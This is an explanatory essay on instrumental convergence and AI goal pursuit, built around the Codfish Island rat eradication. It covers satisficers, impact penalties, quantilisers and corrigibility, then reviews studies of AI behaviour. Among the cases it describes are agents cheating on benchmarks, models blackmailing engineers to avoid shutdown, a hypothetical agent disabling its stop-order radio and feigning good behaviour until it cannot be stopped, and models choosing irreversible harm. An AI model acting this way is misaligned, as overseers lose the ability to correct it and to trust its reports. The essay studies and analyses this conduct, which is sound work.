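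Bostrom also gives several exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. If resources are hard to acquire, or if equally powerful rivals already hold them, it may not be worth seeking more. The reason for self-preservation applies only to goals that extend into the future. An agent that had to clear Codfish Island by December 2000, and was indifferent to everything after that, would have no reason to survive into 2001.

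Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. One candidate is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. By definition, a single-minded optimiser gives weight to every such increase, however small. People often disregard small increases, and someone can sincerely want an island without rats yet see no point in raising the chance from 99.98 to 99.99 per cent.

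### Intelligence and paperclips

Bostrom argues in his *orthogonality thesis* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is as useful for counting grains of sand as for curing diseases. A very intelligent agent therefore wouldn't necessarily see it as foolish to sacrifice a species for a trivial gain.

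The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom does not rely on Hume. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent might plan superbly and lack that understanding. His argument is convincing about which agents are possible, but it does not show that engineers are likely to build one with a bizarre goal.

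*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes a superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field) with the most famous bizarre goal, making as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom blames well-meaning programmers who made a big mistake in designing its goals.

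*Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about AI risk and reasoning, credits the example instead to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the entry, many readers thought the programmers had asked for paperclips and got far too many. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that the programmers aim at some other goal and the AI's internal processes settle on one that seems arbitrary to people. The entry now refers to tiny molecular "squiggles" so that readers don't imagine a paperclip company giving careless orders.

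More careful instructions might prevent a careless order, but they would not help if training produces a goal that nobody chose. The Codfish Island example is easier to follow if we assume the agent has exactly the goal people gave it.

### Two plans for one island

Suppose such an agent ran the island in 1998 with the goal of removing every rat, and had to choose between two plans. The figures for both plans are invented. Plan A spreads long-lasting bait over the whole island and takes no precautions. It has a 97 per cent chance of leaving no rats, and it kills about 2,000 bats and fernbirds. Plan B uses bait that decays sooner, keeps bats in aviaries and puts bait stations where the fernbirds live. It has a 95 per cent chance of leaving no rats, and it kills about 200 bats and fernbirds.

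If the agent scores 1 for an island without rats and 0 for anything else, its expected score is 0.97 under Plan A and 0.95 under Plan B, so it picks Plan A. Plan A would score 0.97 even if it killed every native animal on the island.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) states the general principle that when a measure leaves out features that matter, an agent optimising it will accept arbitrarily large damage to those features for arbitrarily small gains in the measure. This is a strong form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone tries hard to maximise it. The agent does not seek the damage, and would be indifferent between Plan A and a third plan that had the same 97 per cent chance of success and spared the bats. But it would reject any precaution that lowered the score even slightly, and the Department's real precautions probably did.

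The agent might also behave well only to avoid being stopped. If the Department would cancel the campaign on learning that the agent intended Plan A, the agent would have an instrumental reason to propose Plan B, build the aviaries and look after the bats until the helicopters were in the air and nobody could call them back. Bostrom warns against relying on such reasons to keep an agent safe, because its conduct could change as soon as its situation did.

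### After the last rat

Suppose the agent carries out Plan A and kills every rat. It cannot know that it has succeeded, and its estimate of the chance that some rats survived is *f* = 3 per cent. If a thorough search has a chance *d* of finding any survivors, an empty search lowers that estimate to

*f*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *fd*).

With *d* at 90 per cent, *f* falls to about 0.3 per cent after one empty search, 0.03 per cent after two and 0.003 per cent after three. It never reaches zero, so another search always raises the expected score a little. Bostrom makes the same point about an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep counting them and acquire more resources for further checks, as long as no other action had a higher expected score. On Codfish Island the agent might also drop more bait to be sure, and kill the fernbirds that had survived the first time.

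An agent that weighed the value of each search against its cost would eventually stop searching. If a rat-free island were worth NZ$5 million, each search cost NZ$10,000 and the agent could remove any rats it found, then a 3% chance that rats remained and a 90% chance of detecting them would make the first search worth 0.03 × 0.9 × $5 million, or $135,000. If each search found nothing, the second would be worth about $13,900 and the third about $1,400, so the agent would stop after two. A single-minded agent would value money only as a means of removing every rat, so it would spend whatever it had.

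An agent trying to keep the island free of rats for a century would gain far more by keeping people away than by improving the bait, because rats arriving with visitors are a bigger risk than rats surviving the bait. Suppose people land 100 times a year, and each landing has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing rats ashore. The chance of getting through the century's 10,000 landings without an invasion is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With no landings, it would be close to 100 per cent.

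The Department also restricts landings, but it lets its own staff ashore to look after the parrots. The agent would have no such reason to let anyone ashore. It might also stop boats from approaching and kill the rats on Stewart Island, so that fewer could stow away. It would also have a reason to obstruct anyone who wanted to bring kiore back or change the agent's goal.

All this depends on what the agent can do. With only helicopters and bait, it cannot close the sea to shipping, and trying would probably lead people to switch it off. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a result about the role of ability in agents with a fixed goal defined only by outcomes. The paper compares two ways such an agent can perform badly. An agent that knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained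 robot that falls over and lies there. An agent that understands the world perfectly but optimises a goal unrelated to its designer's wishes does much worse, because it can rearrange things on a large scale. The paper calls an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values these two agents achieve.

Marklund and colleagues describe conditions under which almost any fixed goal of this kind leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They give the example of a program that manages the code for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would be unlikely to get a change accepted, so only a competent program could do serious harm. They also prove that limiting the agent's ability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

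The proof assumes an agent that can find the best possible policy, and it is meant for settings where the great majority of outcomes are nearly worthless to the designer. Choosing between two baiting plans is nothing like those settings. The case of an agent that could control all shipping around Stewart Island would be closer.

### Counting kākāpō instead

The Department wanted the rats gone only as a means to other ends, so an obvious improvement is to score the agent on one of those ends, such as the number of living kākāpō.

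An agent that wanted as many parrots as possible would avoid some of these harms. It would certainly move the parrots before dropping poison, which the agent that wanted no rats had no reason to do. It would search for rats only if that helped the parrots, and it might not poison them at all if guarding the nests produced as many chicks for less effort. It would still let bats and fernbirds die whenever saving them meant losing even one parrot. It would also still have reasons to keep out visitors, who might bring disease, and to prevent anyone from changing its goal to include petrels.

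Under the new goal, the agent would cage every kākāpō if the birds bred faster in cages, under lights and on a controlled diet. That would defeat the recovery plan's vision of an unmanaged population. A head count was a reasonable measure of success for people who had no intention of farming the birds.

Someone could add wild kākāpō, bats, fernbirds and petrels to the goal, and each addition would prevent some harm. But it is hard to know when the list is complete, and even the Department could easily have left off the fernbirds.

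In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the pessimistic argument about what happens if the list is slightly wrong. In ordinary situations, a slightly wrong goal and the right one recommend much the same actions. Extreme optimisation searches a far larger space of possibilities, where the two goals may recommend very different actions. Guarding nests raises both the number of kākāpō and the health of the wild population, but keeping the birds in cages could raise the number without helping the wild population.

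Carlsmith does not think this argument is conclusive. Anyone who makes it needs to explain when and why the two goals diverge. It also seems to apply to people, since no two of them have exactly the same values. If any small difference were ruinous, nearly everyone would count as a paperclip maximiser from someone else's point of view. He thinks many people with such power would do far better than a paperclip maximiser, and he is surely right. So some errors in a goal must be tolerable, but nobody can reliably tell which ones before the agent acts.

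### Settling for enough

Researchers have proposed several ways to make an agent less extreme without perfecting its goal. One is to build a *satisficer*, which accepts any option whose expected score reaches a threshold instead of looking for the best one.

With *t* at 0.95, both plans for Codfish Island are acceptable. The agent may well choose Plan A, because it is simpler and the agent might find it first. Raising *t* to 0.96 rules out Plan B. Lowering it to 0.90 allows more plans, some of which may be worse than Plan A. No value of *t* makes the agent prefer the plan that spares the bats, because their deaths still have no effect on the score.

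A satisficer would stop searching much more readily than a maximiser. With a threshold of 99.9 per cent, the agent in the earlier example would stop after two empty searches. Once the island was clear, a satisficer that required a 95 per cent chance of keeping it clear for a century could allow about 500 landings in that time, or five a year, whereas the maximiser would allow none.

A well-known objection to satisficers, which appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is that a satisficer might reach its threshold by building a maximiser to do the work. Maximising is often a very effective way to do well enough, and nothing in the definition of a satisficer forbids building one.

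### Charging for side effects

An *impact penalty* deals with the bats more directly. The agent subtracts something from its score for the changes it causes, so that a plan with a chance *P* of success and an impact *I* is worth *P* − *λI*, where *λ* is the weight of the penalty. The agent then prefers Plan B if

*λ* > (0.97 − 0.95) / (*I*ᴀ − *I*ʙ).

If *I* is the number of native animals killed, in thousands, the difference in impact is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. Any weight above 0.02/1.8, or about 0.011, makes the agent choose Plan B.

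The result depends heavily on what the penalty covers. A penalty that counts only bats and fernbirds would leave out any other species, just as the original goal left out the bats. A cruder penalty that counts every dead animal avoids that gap but also counts the rats. The table gives the scores with *λ* at 0.1 and 10,000 rats on the island.

| Option | Chance of no rats | Native animals killed | Score, counting native animals | Score, counting all animals |
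|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.97 | 2,000 | 0.77 | −0.23 |
| Plan B | 0.95 | 200 | 0.93 | −0.07 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the cruder measure, the agent's best option is to do nothing. With a smaller weight, the campaign could go ahead, because Plan B still scores highest for any *λ* between about 0.011 and 0.093. But whoever set the weight would need a fair idea of the harm beforehand to know roughly where that range lay.

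An agent penalised heavily for all change would treat the island's recovery as damage. The Department wanted seedlings to come up and seabirds to return, and neither would have happened to the same extent if it had left the rats alone. Some people would say that the cruder measure is right because the rats could suffer too, but that defence fails for measures that count every kind of change.

### Staying close to what people would do

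Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a different kind of agent called a *quantiliser*. It starts from a distribution over actions, *γ*, such as the plans people would ordinarily propose, weighted by how likely people are to propose each one. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the best fraction *q*.

The attraction is a guarantee about harm. Restricting the choice to the best fraction *q* can make any one plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was under *γ*. So if *h* is the harm a plan does, and harm is never negative,

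expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/*q*) × average of *h* under *γ*.

MIRI explains that picking from the top 10 per cent does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as following *γ*, and picking from the top 1 per cent does at most 100 times as much.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely human plans for Codfish Island. Four are like Plan A, 36 are like Plan B, and the other 60 are cautious plans that each have a 90 per cent chance of success and kill 50 native animals. The 100 plans kill an average of 182 native animals each.

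| Fraction *q* | Chance of no rats | Expected native animals killed | Upper limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (an average human plan) | 92.1% | 182 | 182 |
| 0.4 | 95.2% | 380 | 455 |
| 0.1 | 95.8% | 920 | 1,820 |
| 0.04 (always Plan A) | 97.0% | 2,000 | 4,550 |

When *q* is 0.1, the 36 plans like Plan B tie for the last six places. The formal definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among tied plans in proportion to each plan's initial probability.

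In this example the quantiliser does not protect the bats especially well. At *q* = 0.1 it kills five times as many native animals as the average human plan and improves success by less than four percentage points. Its main advantage is that it rarely chooses plans that hardly anyone would propose. If one human plan in a million involved driving every boat out of the strait, a quantiliser with *q* at 0.1 would choose it with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, however high it scored, whereas a maximiser would always choose it if it scored best. The same reasoning answers the objection to satisficers, because if *γ* gives a very low probability to handing the island over to a maximiser, the quantiliser is unlikely to do it either.

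The guarantee depends on the distribution the quantiliser draws from. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers quantilisers, but these draw uniformly from all the available options, so they aren't limited by what humans tend to do. Even a distribution of real human plans can include harmful ones. The Department's careful campaign seems to have killed most of the fernbirds, and an agent that imitated it would do the same.

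MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers also behave poorly in repeated games. Repetition could weaken the guarantee. If the agent chooses separately each day with *q* at 0.1, a particular sequence of five choices can become up to 100,000 times as likely as it was among people. Choosing one plan for the whole campaign avoids this, but then the agent cannot respond to rain after the first bait drop.

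### Letting people stop it

These remedies would matter less if people could call off a plan that was going wrong. Researchers call an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down *corrigibility*. Omohundro's chess robot and the agent on Codfish Island both lack it.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the Department will radio an order to abandon Plan A, in which case some rats would certainly survive. The agent's expected score is 0.9 × 0.97, or 0.873, with the radio on and 0.97 with it off, so the agent turns it off.

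A direct rule against touching the radio may not be enough. Omohundro expects a powerful system to treat barriers as problems to solve. He suggests that a system given a revulsion at changing its own code might build another agent to do the work. The agent on Codfish Island could obey the rule about the radio and still drop all the bait in one night, before anyone in the office was awake to send an order.

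Another idea is to compensate the agent with a score *s* whenever people stop it. Its expected score with the radio on is then 0.873 + 0.1*s*. If *s* is below 0.97, the agent still prefers to block the order. If *s* is above 0.97, it prefers to be stopped, and might do something alarming to make sure that happens. It is indifferent only when *s* is exactly 0.97, and then it has no reason to mend the radio if it breaks.

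A more promising approach is to make the agent unsure what people want, and give it the goal of doing that, whatever it turns out to be. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Plan A is worth +1 to the Department, and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −2 because the bats matter so much. Going ahead regardless is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the Department knows the true value *U* and will stop the plan only when *U* is negative, leaving the radio on is worth 0.8. In general,

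E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0),

so an agent of this kind never expects to lose by letting well-informed people decide.

The argument weakens if people make mistakes. If the Department always stopped a bad plan but also stopped a good one 60 per cent of the time, leaving the radio on would be worth only 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the agent would do better to ignore the order. The agent also loses its incentive to leave the radio on once it is certain what people want, even if it is wrong. The approach works best while the agent knows it has a lot to learn about what people want, and it still requires someone to build an agent that wants to learn this.

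### Why anyone would build it

Many people find the paperclip story silly because no sensible person would give a powerful machine such a bare goal. One participant in the online discussion *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* argues that nobody will ever train a paperclip maximiser, and worries that people who rightly dismiss the example will dismiss the wider danger too. Another points out that the agent has no primary goal of avoiding harm, obeying people or shutting down when told to. This criticism is fair. The Department would never have told an agent to remove the rats and ignore everything else.

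The usual reply is that people train modern AI systems rather than writing in their goals line by line, and training may produce a goal that differs from the one they had in mind. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* argues that the popular version of the story hides this problem, which is that nobody really knows how to give an AI the values they choose. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) begin their outline of the standard argument about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals with the difficulty of specifying what people want. They compare it to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. In their outline, the system resists when people notice the mistake and try to correct it, because correction would interfere with its goal.

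Suppose engineers train an agent on dozens of islands where rats are the only mammals, and reward it whenever an island ends up without them. An agent pursuing "no rats" would earn the same rewards as one pursuing "no mammals", so the training could produce either. Codfish Island also has bats. An agent that had learned "no rats" might kill them by accident, but one that had learned "no mammals" would hunt them down, and its goal would also require removing the staff.

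The engineers could solve this particular problem by adding islands with bats to the training, but that would not help with differences they had not thought of. Developers also commonly train the main system to score well on a *reward model*, a second system that learns to predict human preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the main system then maximises a model of human judgement rather than the judgement itself. It cites an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which the score on such a model kept rising while performance by the intended standard peaked and then fell. That standard was itself a computer model standing in for people, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about human preferences.

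The reply shows that an agent could acquire a goal that nobody would have set on purpose, but not that it would pursue that goal single-mindedly. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Carlsmith quotes, expects the first artificial minds to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. Soares still thinks they could end up with the wrong goals as they resolve their inner conflicts. But Carlsmith remarks that human minds also seem to be a tangle of conflicting motives, and people have not usually resolved the conflict by giving up everything for one of them.

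## How today's AI systems pursue goals

Today's leading AI systems are large language models, and nobody writes a goal such as "no rats" into them. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. They then train it on examples of good behaviour, on people's preferences, and through *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on practice tasks. Given tools such as a web browser and a command line, the model can work as an agent. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups ran experiments that bear on whether such agents behave like single-minded optimisers.

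### Keeping two quantities in balance

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can manage more than one objective at once. They used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and four simple games. Each game lasted 100 steps, and each model played it ten times. At every step the model received the current numbers, its past actions and a separate reward for each objective, and replied with one or two numbers.

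In one game, the model had to hold a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. The model earned a point for each unit it added. Whenever the quantity was more than ten units from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of that distance. Both models mostly kept the quantity near the target.

The models did much worse with two independent quantities. In one run, GPT-4o mini played sensibly for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second quantity until it was more than 200 units too high. In another, it added larger and larger amounts, up to 325 in a single step, and finished nearly 11,000 units over the target.

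In another game, two totals could grow without limit, but each extra unit was worth less than the one before, and the model lost points if the totals diverged. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon began putting all ten units it was allowed per step into the first total, which ended at 1,076 while the second stayed at 154. Telling the models to balance the totals helped, but some runs still failed.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that these failures "systematically resemble runaway optimisers". The resemblance is only partial, because an agent that maximised the sum of the separate rewards would have passed both tests, and these actions scored terribly on that sum. Claude's last step in that run gained about one point for the harvest and lost 460 for the imbalance. GPT-4o mini's step of 325 units gained 325 points and lost about 110,000.

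The failures look like a habit that reinforces itself. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest, among other explanations, that the models copy their own recent actions, or that training teaches them that more is usually better. They did not test either explanation. Both models were already old by 2026, and the researchers chose the published runs to illustrate failures and reported no overall failure rates. The experiment shows that a language model can neglect one objective while pursuing another, but not how often current models do so.

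### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found a way to measure the difference between pursuing the wrong goal and losing the thread. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right amount of bait is 8 kilograms per hectare. A model that always recommends 10 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that recommends 6 half the time and 10 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. An agent that skilfully pursued the wrong goal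 would make much the same mistake every time, so its error-incoherence would be low.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because the models reasoned longer on harder questions. But even among attempts at the same question, the longer half were less consistent than the shorter half, though about as accurate.

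The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. They tended to be less consistent on the hardest questions, but that trend was noisy. Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can also rise while total error falls. For example, if bias fell from 50 to 2 and variance from 50 to 8 in a larger model (invented figures), error-incoherence would rise from 50 to 80 per cent, but total error would fall by 90 per cent.

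Inconsistent errors are easier to correct than consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. The second bait drop on Codfish Island helped for a similar reason. If each drop missed a random 1 per cent of the ground, both would miss only 0.01 per cent, but if the pilots missed the same cliff both times, that cliff would still have no bait. Averaging is rarely possible for actions in the world, though, because an action such as poisoning an island changes the conditions for any later attempt.

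Hägele and colleagues expect from these results that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a bad goal. Their evidence is good for tasks with a known right answer, which is mostly what they tested. They believe the training rewards for these tasks matched what people wanted. Where rewards don't match, they worry that consistent error could dominate as models improve. The study therefore gives little evidence about an agent that competently does the wrong thing because that is what people rewarded.

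### Passing the test without doing the work

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measure an AI system is trained or tested on without doing what the measure was meant to capture. On Codfish Island, an agent judged only by whether the 180 traps caught anything could have removed the rats near the traps and left rats everywhere else.

Programming is an obvious place to look for reward hacking, because automated tests often decide whether a program counts as finished. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a written description of a program and visible tests that checked its features one at a time, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features, as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of reward hacking.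 It probably also includes failures from lack of skill, since a weak programmer can build parts that work separately but fail together.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents did as well as how they scored. It gave nine agents tasks in ten categories and left an opportunity to cheat in most of them. In one task, the agent had to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, while a file elsewhere on the computer held the coordinates. Trying to read the file counted as cheating, but noticing it did not. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each of several agents cheated. For software engineering, it gives the percentage of tasks on which each agent cheated at least once.

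| Agent | Software engineering | Knowledge work | Board games | Mathematical research | Average of all ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 100 | 2 | 92 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 55 | 25 | 90 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 53 | 94 | 34 | 75 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 100 | 82 | 95 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 40 | 93 | 98 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15 | 55 | 100 | 98 | 78 |

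These rates are high but very uneven. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated every time in knowledge work and almost never in board games, while GPT-6 Sol cheated in most of its board games but in none of the software tasks. An agent that pursued only a high score would presumably cheat wherever cheating seemed likely to work. The unevenness suggests that the agents have habits that training has encouraged in some settings and discouraged in others, though some agents may have missed some of the opportunities to cheat.

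One of Claude Opus 5's attempts is even harder to reconcile with a single clear goal. The task was to design a protein for a manager's assessment. After a checking tool had rejected seven of the model's designs, the model found a colleague's submission. It reasoned that using this work would misrepresent its own abilities and that it should not look, but it opened the file in its next action.

Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions could reduce cheating substantially but did not end it. In a chess task, rewording one sentence so that the aim was to show chess ability against other players also made cheating much rarer. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

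In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested models on 20 hard programming tasks, three times each, after removing the published solutions from the computer. Nearly every model still searched for the solutions, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments where solutions had leaked. That is plausible, but Gui could not inspect the training, and some of the searches counted are ones an honest engineer might make.

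Other tests give much lower figures. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the cheating rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The benchmarks use different tasks and definitions of cheating, so comparing their results can't reveal a trend. But Phan and colleagues also ran some earlier models on matched tasks, and these cheated less than the newer ones even when they found an opportunity. Greater capability alone evidently does not solve the problem.

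### Orders to ignore everything else

A model can recognise harm and still choose it to meet a goal. *ManagerBench* (2025) gave models a choice between meeting an operational goal harmfully and avoiding the harm, and many chose the harmful option. The fault was in their priorities rather than their understanding, because the models broadly agreed with people when asked to rate the harm on a seven-point scale.

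The experiment in *Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026) comes closest to the situation on Codfish Island. Northen and Wang gave models decisions in which one option served everyone's interests and another did irreversible harm, for instance to living systems, for a short-term gain. They then raised the pressure in six stages. The table shows how often an open model from the Qwen3 family chose the irreversible option in 22 scenarios.

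| Pressure on the model | Irreversible choices out of 22 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A performance target | 0 |
| One metric as the sole objective | 2 |
| A threat to decommission the model | 3 |
| An instruction to ignore side effects | 14 |
| Maximum pressure | 17 |

The large increase came when the instructions said to ignore side effects. The model normally considered side effects and mostly stopped when told to, which looks more like obedience than the fixation of Bostrom's paperclip maker. That is not very reassuring, because a manager under pressure might well tell an agent that only one number matters.

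Northen and Wang also gave the model a modest amount of further training on documents about outcomes that are good for people, nature and AI systems. Under maximum pressure, the most lightly trained version made the irreversible choice in 1 of 22 scenarios, and the most heavily trained version made it in 7. Both versions still went ahead in all 16 scenarios where doing so was right, including some about controlling crop pests, so neither had simply learned to refuse.

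Northen and Wang ran each test only once, so small differences mean little. Updating a software library alone moved the untrained model's overall score from 0.250 to 0.196, on a scale where 0 means it never made the irreversible choice and 1 means it always did. Across 21 widely available models, scores ranged from 0 to 0.927. Two Claude models scored 0, but the researchers had used Claude models to help write the scenarios, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured models from the same family.

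### Whether training in values carries over

An agent trained only on islands without bats may behave badly on an island that has them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a real version of this problem at Anthropic, Claude's developer. In earlier tests with fictional scenarios, models from several companies had sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

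Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI turned down a similar temptation. The model's average rate of misbehaviour in three such tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

They got the same result from a set of examples one twenty-eighth the size, in which the AI faced no temptation itself but gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. The model trained on this advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often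 than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

In another experiment, researchers trained a model on stories about AI characters behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further tests, the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

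These results are encouraging because the training was very different from the tests. But Anthropic was testing its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, and Kutasov and colleagues accept that other situations could still produce harmful behaviour. They also do not believe these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its practice tasks encouraged it. The CheatBench results are consistent with that warning. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in nearly half of its attempts on average, although it was presumably trained with these techniques, which Anthropic has used on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5.

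### Complex minds and simple incentives

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the argument that AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity. He thinks the argument depends on a hidden assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He writes that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex. He does not dismiss the danger, and describes more moderate ways a model might come to seek power.

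This description largely fits present models. Agents that cheat on one kind of task but not another, and make different mistakes on each attempt, do not have one narrow goal that explains everything they do.

Amodei's critics reply that the danger doesn't depend on fixation, because instrumental convergence applies whatever the agent's psychology. Yudkowsky has argued that the danger comes from facts about the world rather than the details of the machine. If a plan that kills people would produce more paperclips, a strong enough search for ways to make paperclips will find it.

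The critics are right that having several goals is no protection in itself. If the agent on Codfish Island valued five things, and finishing its plan helped all five, then switching off the radio would help all five too. A goal that counts against switching off the radio could change its choice. With the earlier figures, if the agent also lost *w* points whenever it blocked an order, switching off the radio would be worth 0.97 − 0.1*w*. Leaving it on would still be worth 0.873, so the agent would leave it on if *w* were above 0.97. Having more goals therefore helps only if they include the right ones and those have enough weight.

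Defenders of Amodei's position distinguish having an incentive from acting on it. A programming agent might understand that taking over the world would slightly raise its chance of finishing a program, but still just write the program. Its training shaped it to write code, not to maximise the probability that the code exists. Many people would likewise understand an argument for seizing power without wanting to act on it. Critics answer that planning backwards from a desired outcome is extremely effective, especially in fierce competition. If one developer builds a capable system that doesn't seek power, the critics expect that another could build a stronger one that does.

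The blackmail tests support parts of both positions. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that being decommissioned would stop them from serving the goal in their instructions. This is Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, though nobody had designed these models to have a single goal. After training on ethical advice, a model facing the same incentive considered blackmail, rejected it as wrong and decided to accept the shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the original behaviour came partly from science fiction in the training text, with the model continuing what looked like a dramatic story. If so, the blackmail is weaker evidence of a stable drive for self-preservation than the models' reasoning suggests.

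People still disagree about whether training can keep incentives from becoming motives as developers reward models for results on longer and harder tasks. The advice training succeeded, which is a reason to think it can, but the cheating shows that rewarding results can teach a model to disregard what people meant.

### A trap that must tell rats from weka

An AI system can also harm wildlife without pursuing any goal of its own. The ecologist Will Godsoe and the mathematician Claire Postlethwaite built a mathematical model of a trap that uses AI to recognise rats in a place where weka also live. The trap should kill the rats and release the weka. This is close to the task on Codfish Island, except that the weka had also been a target there.

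Godsoe and Postlethwaite (2025) start with a trap that misidentifies 70 per cent of the rats as weka and lets them go, and misidentifies 1 per cent of the weka as rats and kills them. Compared with no trapping, this leaves far fewer rats and slightly more weka. They then make the trap better at recognising rats. At first the rats decline further and the weka increase, but with further improvement both species suddenly die out.

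The explanation is that a trap can't catch anything else until it resets. While rats are common, they keep many of the traps occupied, which protects the weka. Suppose there are 100 traps, rats fill 90 of them each night, and a weka enters each open trap every other night on average. With 1 per cent of those weka mistaken for rats, the traps kill about 18 weka a year. Once the rats are gone, all 100 traps are open and kill about 180 a year at the same error rate. If the weka can replace only 100 losses a year, they die out. (These figures are invented, and the published model follows both populations as they change.)

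This result doesn't require an optimiser. The trap only sorts animals into two kinds, and it gets better at doing so. Tests on photographs would show its accuracy rising until the weka disappeared. Testing the trap alone could not reveal the problem, because the harm depends on how many rats are left, which the trap itself changes.

The result comes from a mathematical model and depends on how quickly weka breed and how often they enter traps. It also requires people to leave the traps set after rats become scarce. If they counted the weka as well as the rats, they could remove the traps in time.

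## What the case says about AI and human extinction

A stronger agent can destroy a weaker one in several ways, and New Zealand's islands offer an example of each. The Department of Conservation killed most of Codfish Island's fernbirds as a *side effect* of a campaign against another species. On the mainland, larger rats *took the resources* that kiore needed. The Department killed the kiore on Codfish Island because they were an *obstacle*. It had no use for their bodies, but they ate the eggs, chicks and seedlings it wanted to survive.

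A victim's behaviour affects whether it is killed only if the victim is an obstacle. The fernbirds could have done nothing to make the Department spare them, because their behaviour was not why it used the poison. But the Department would have had little reason to kill the kiore if they had eaten only grass.

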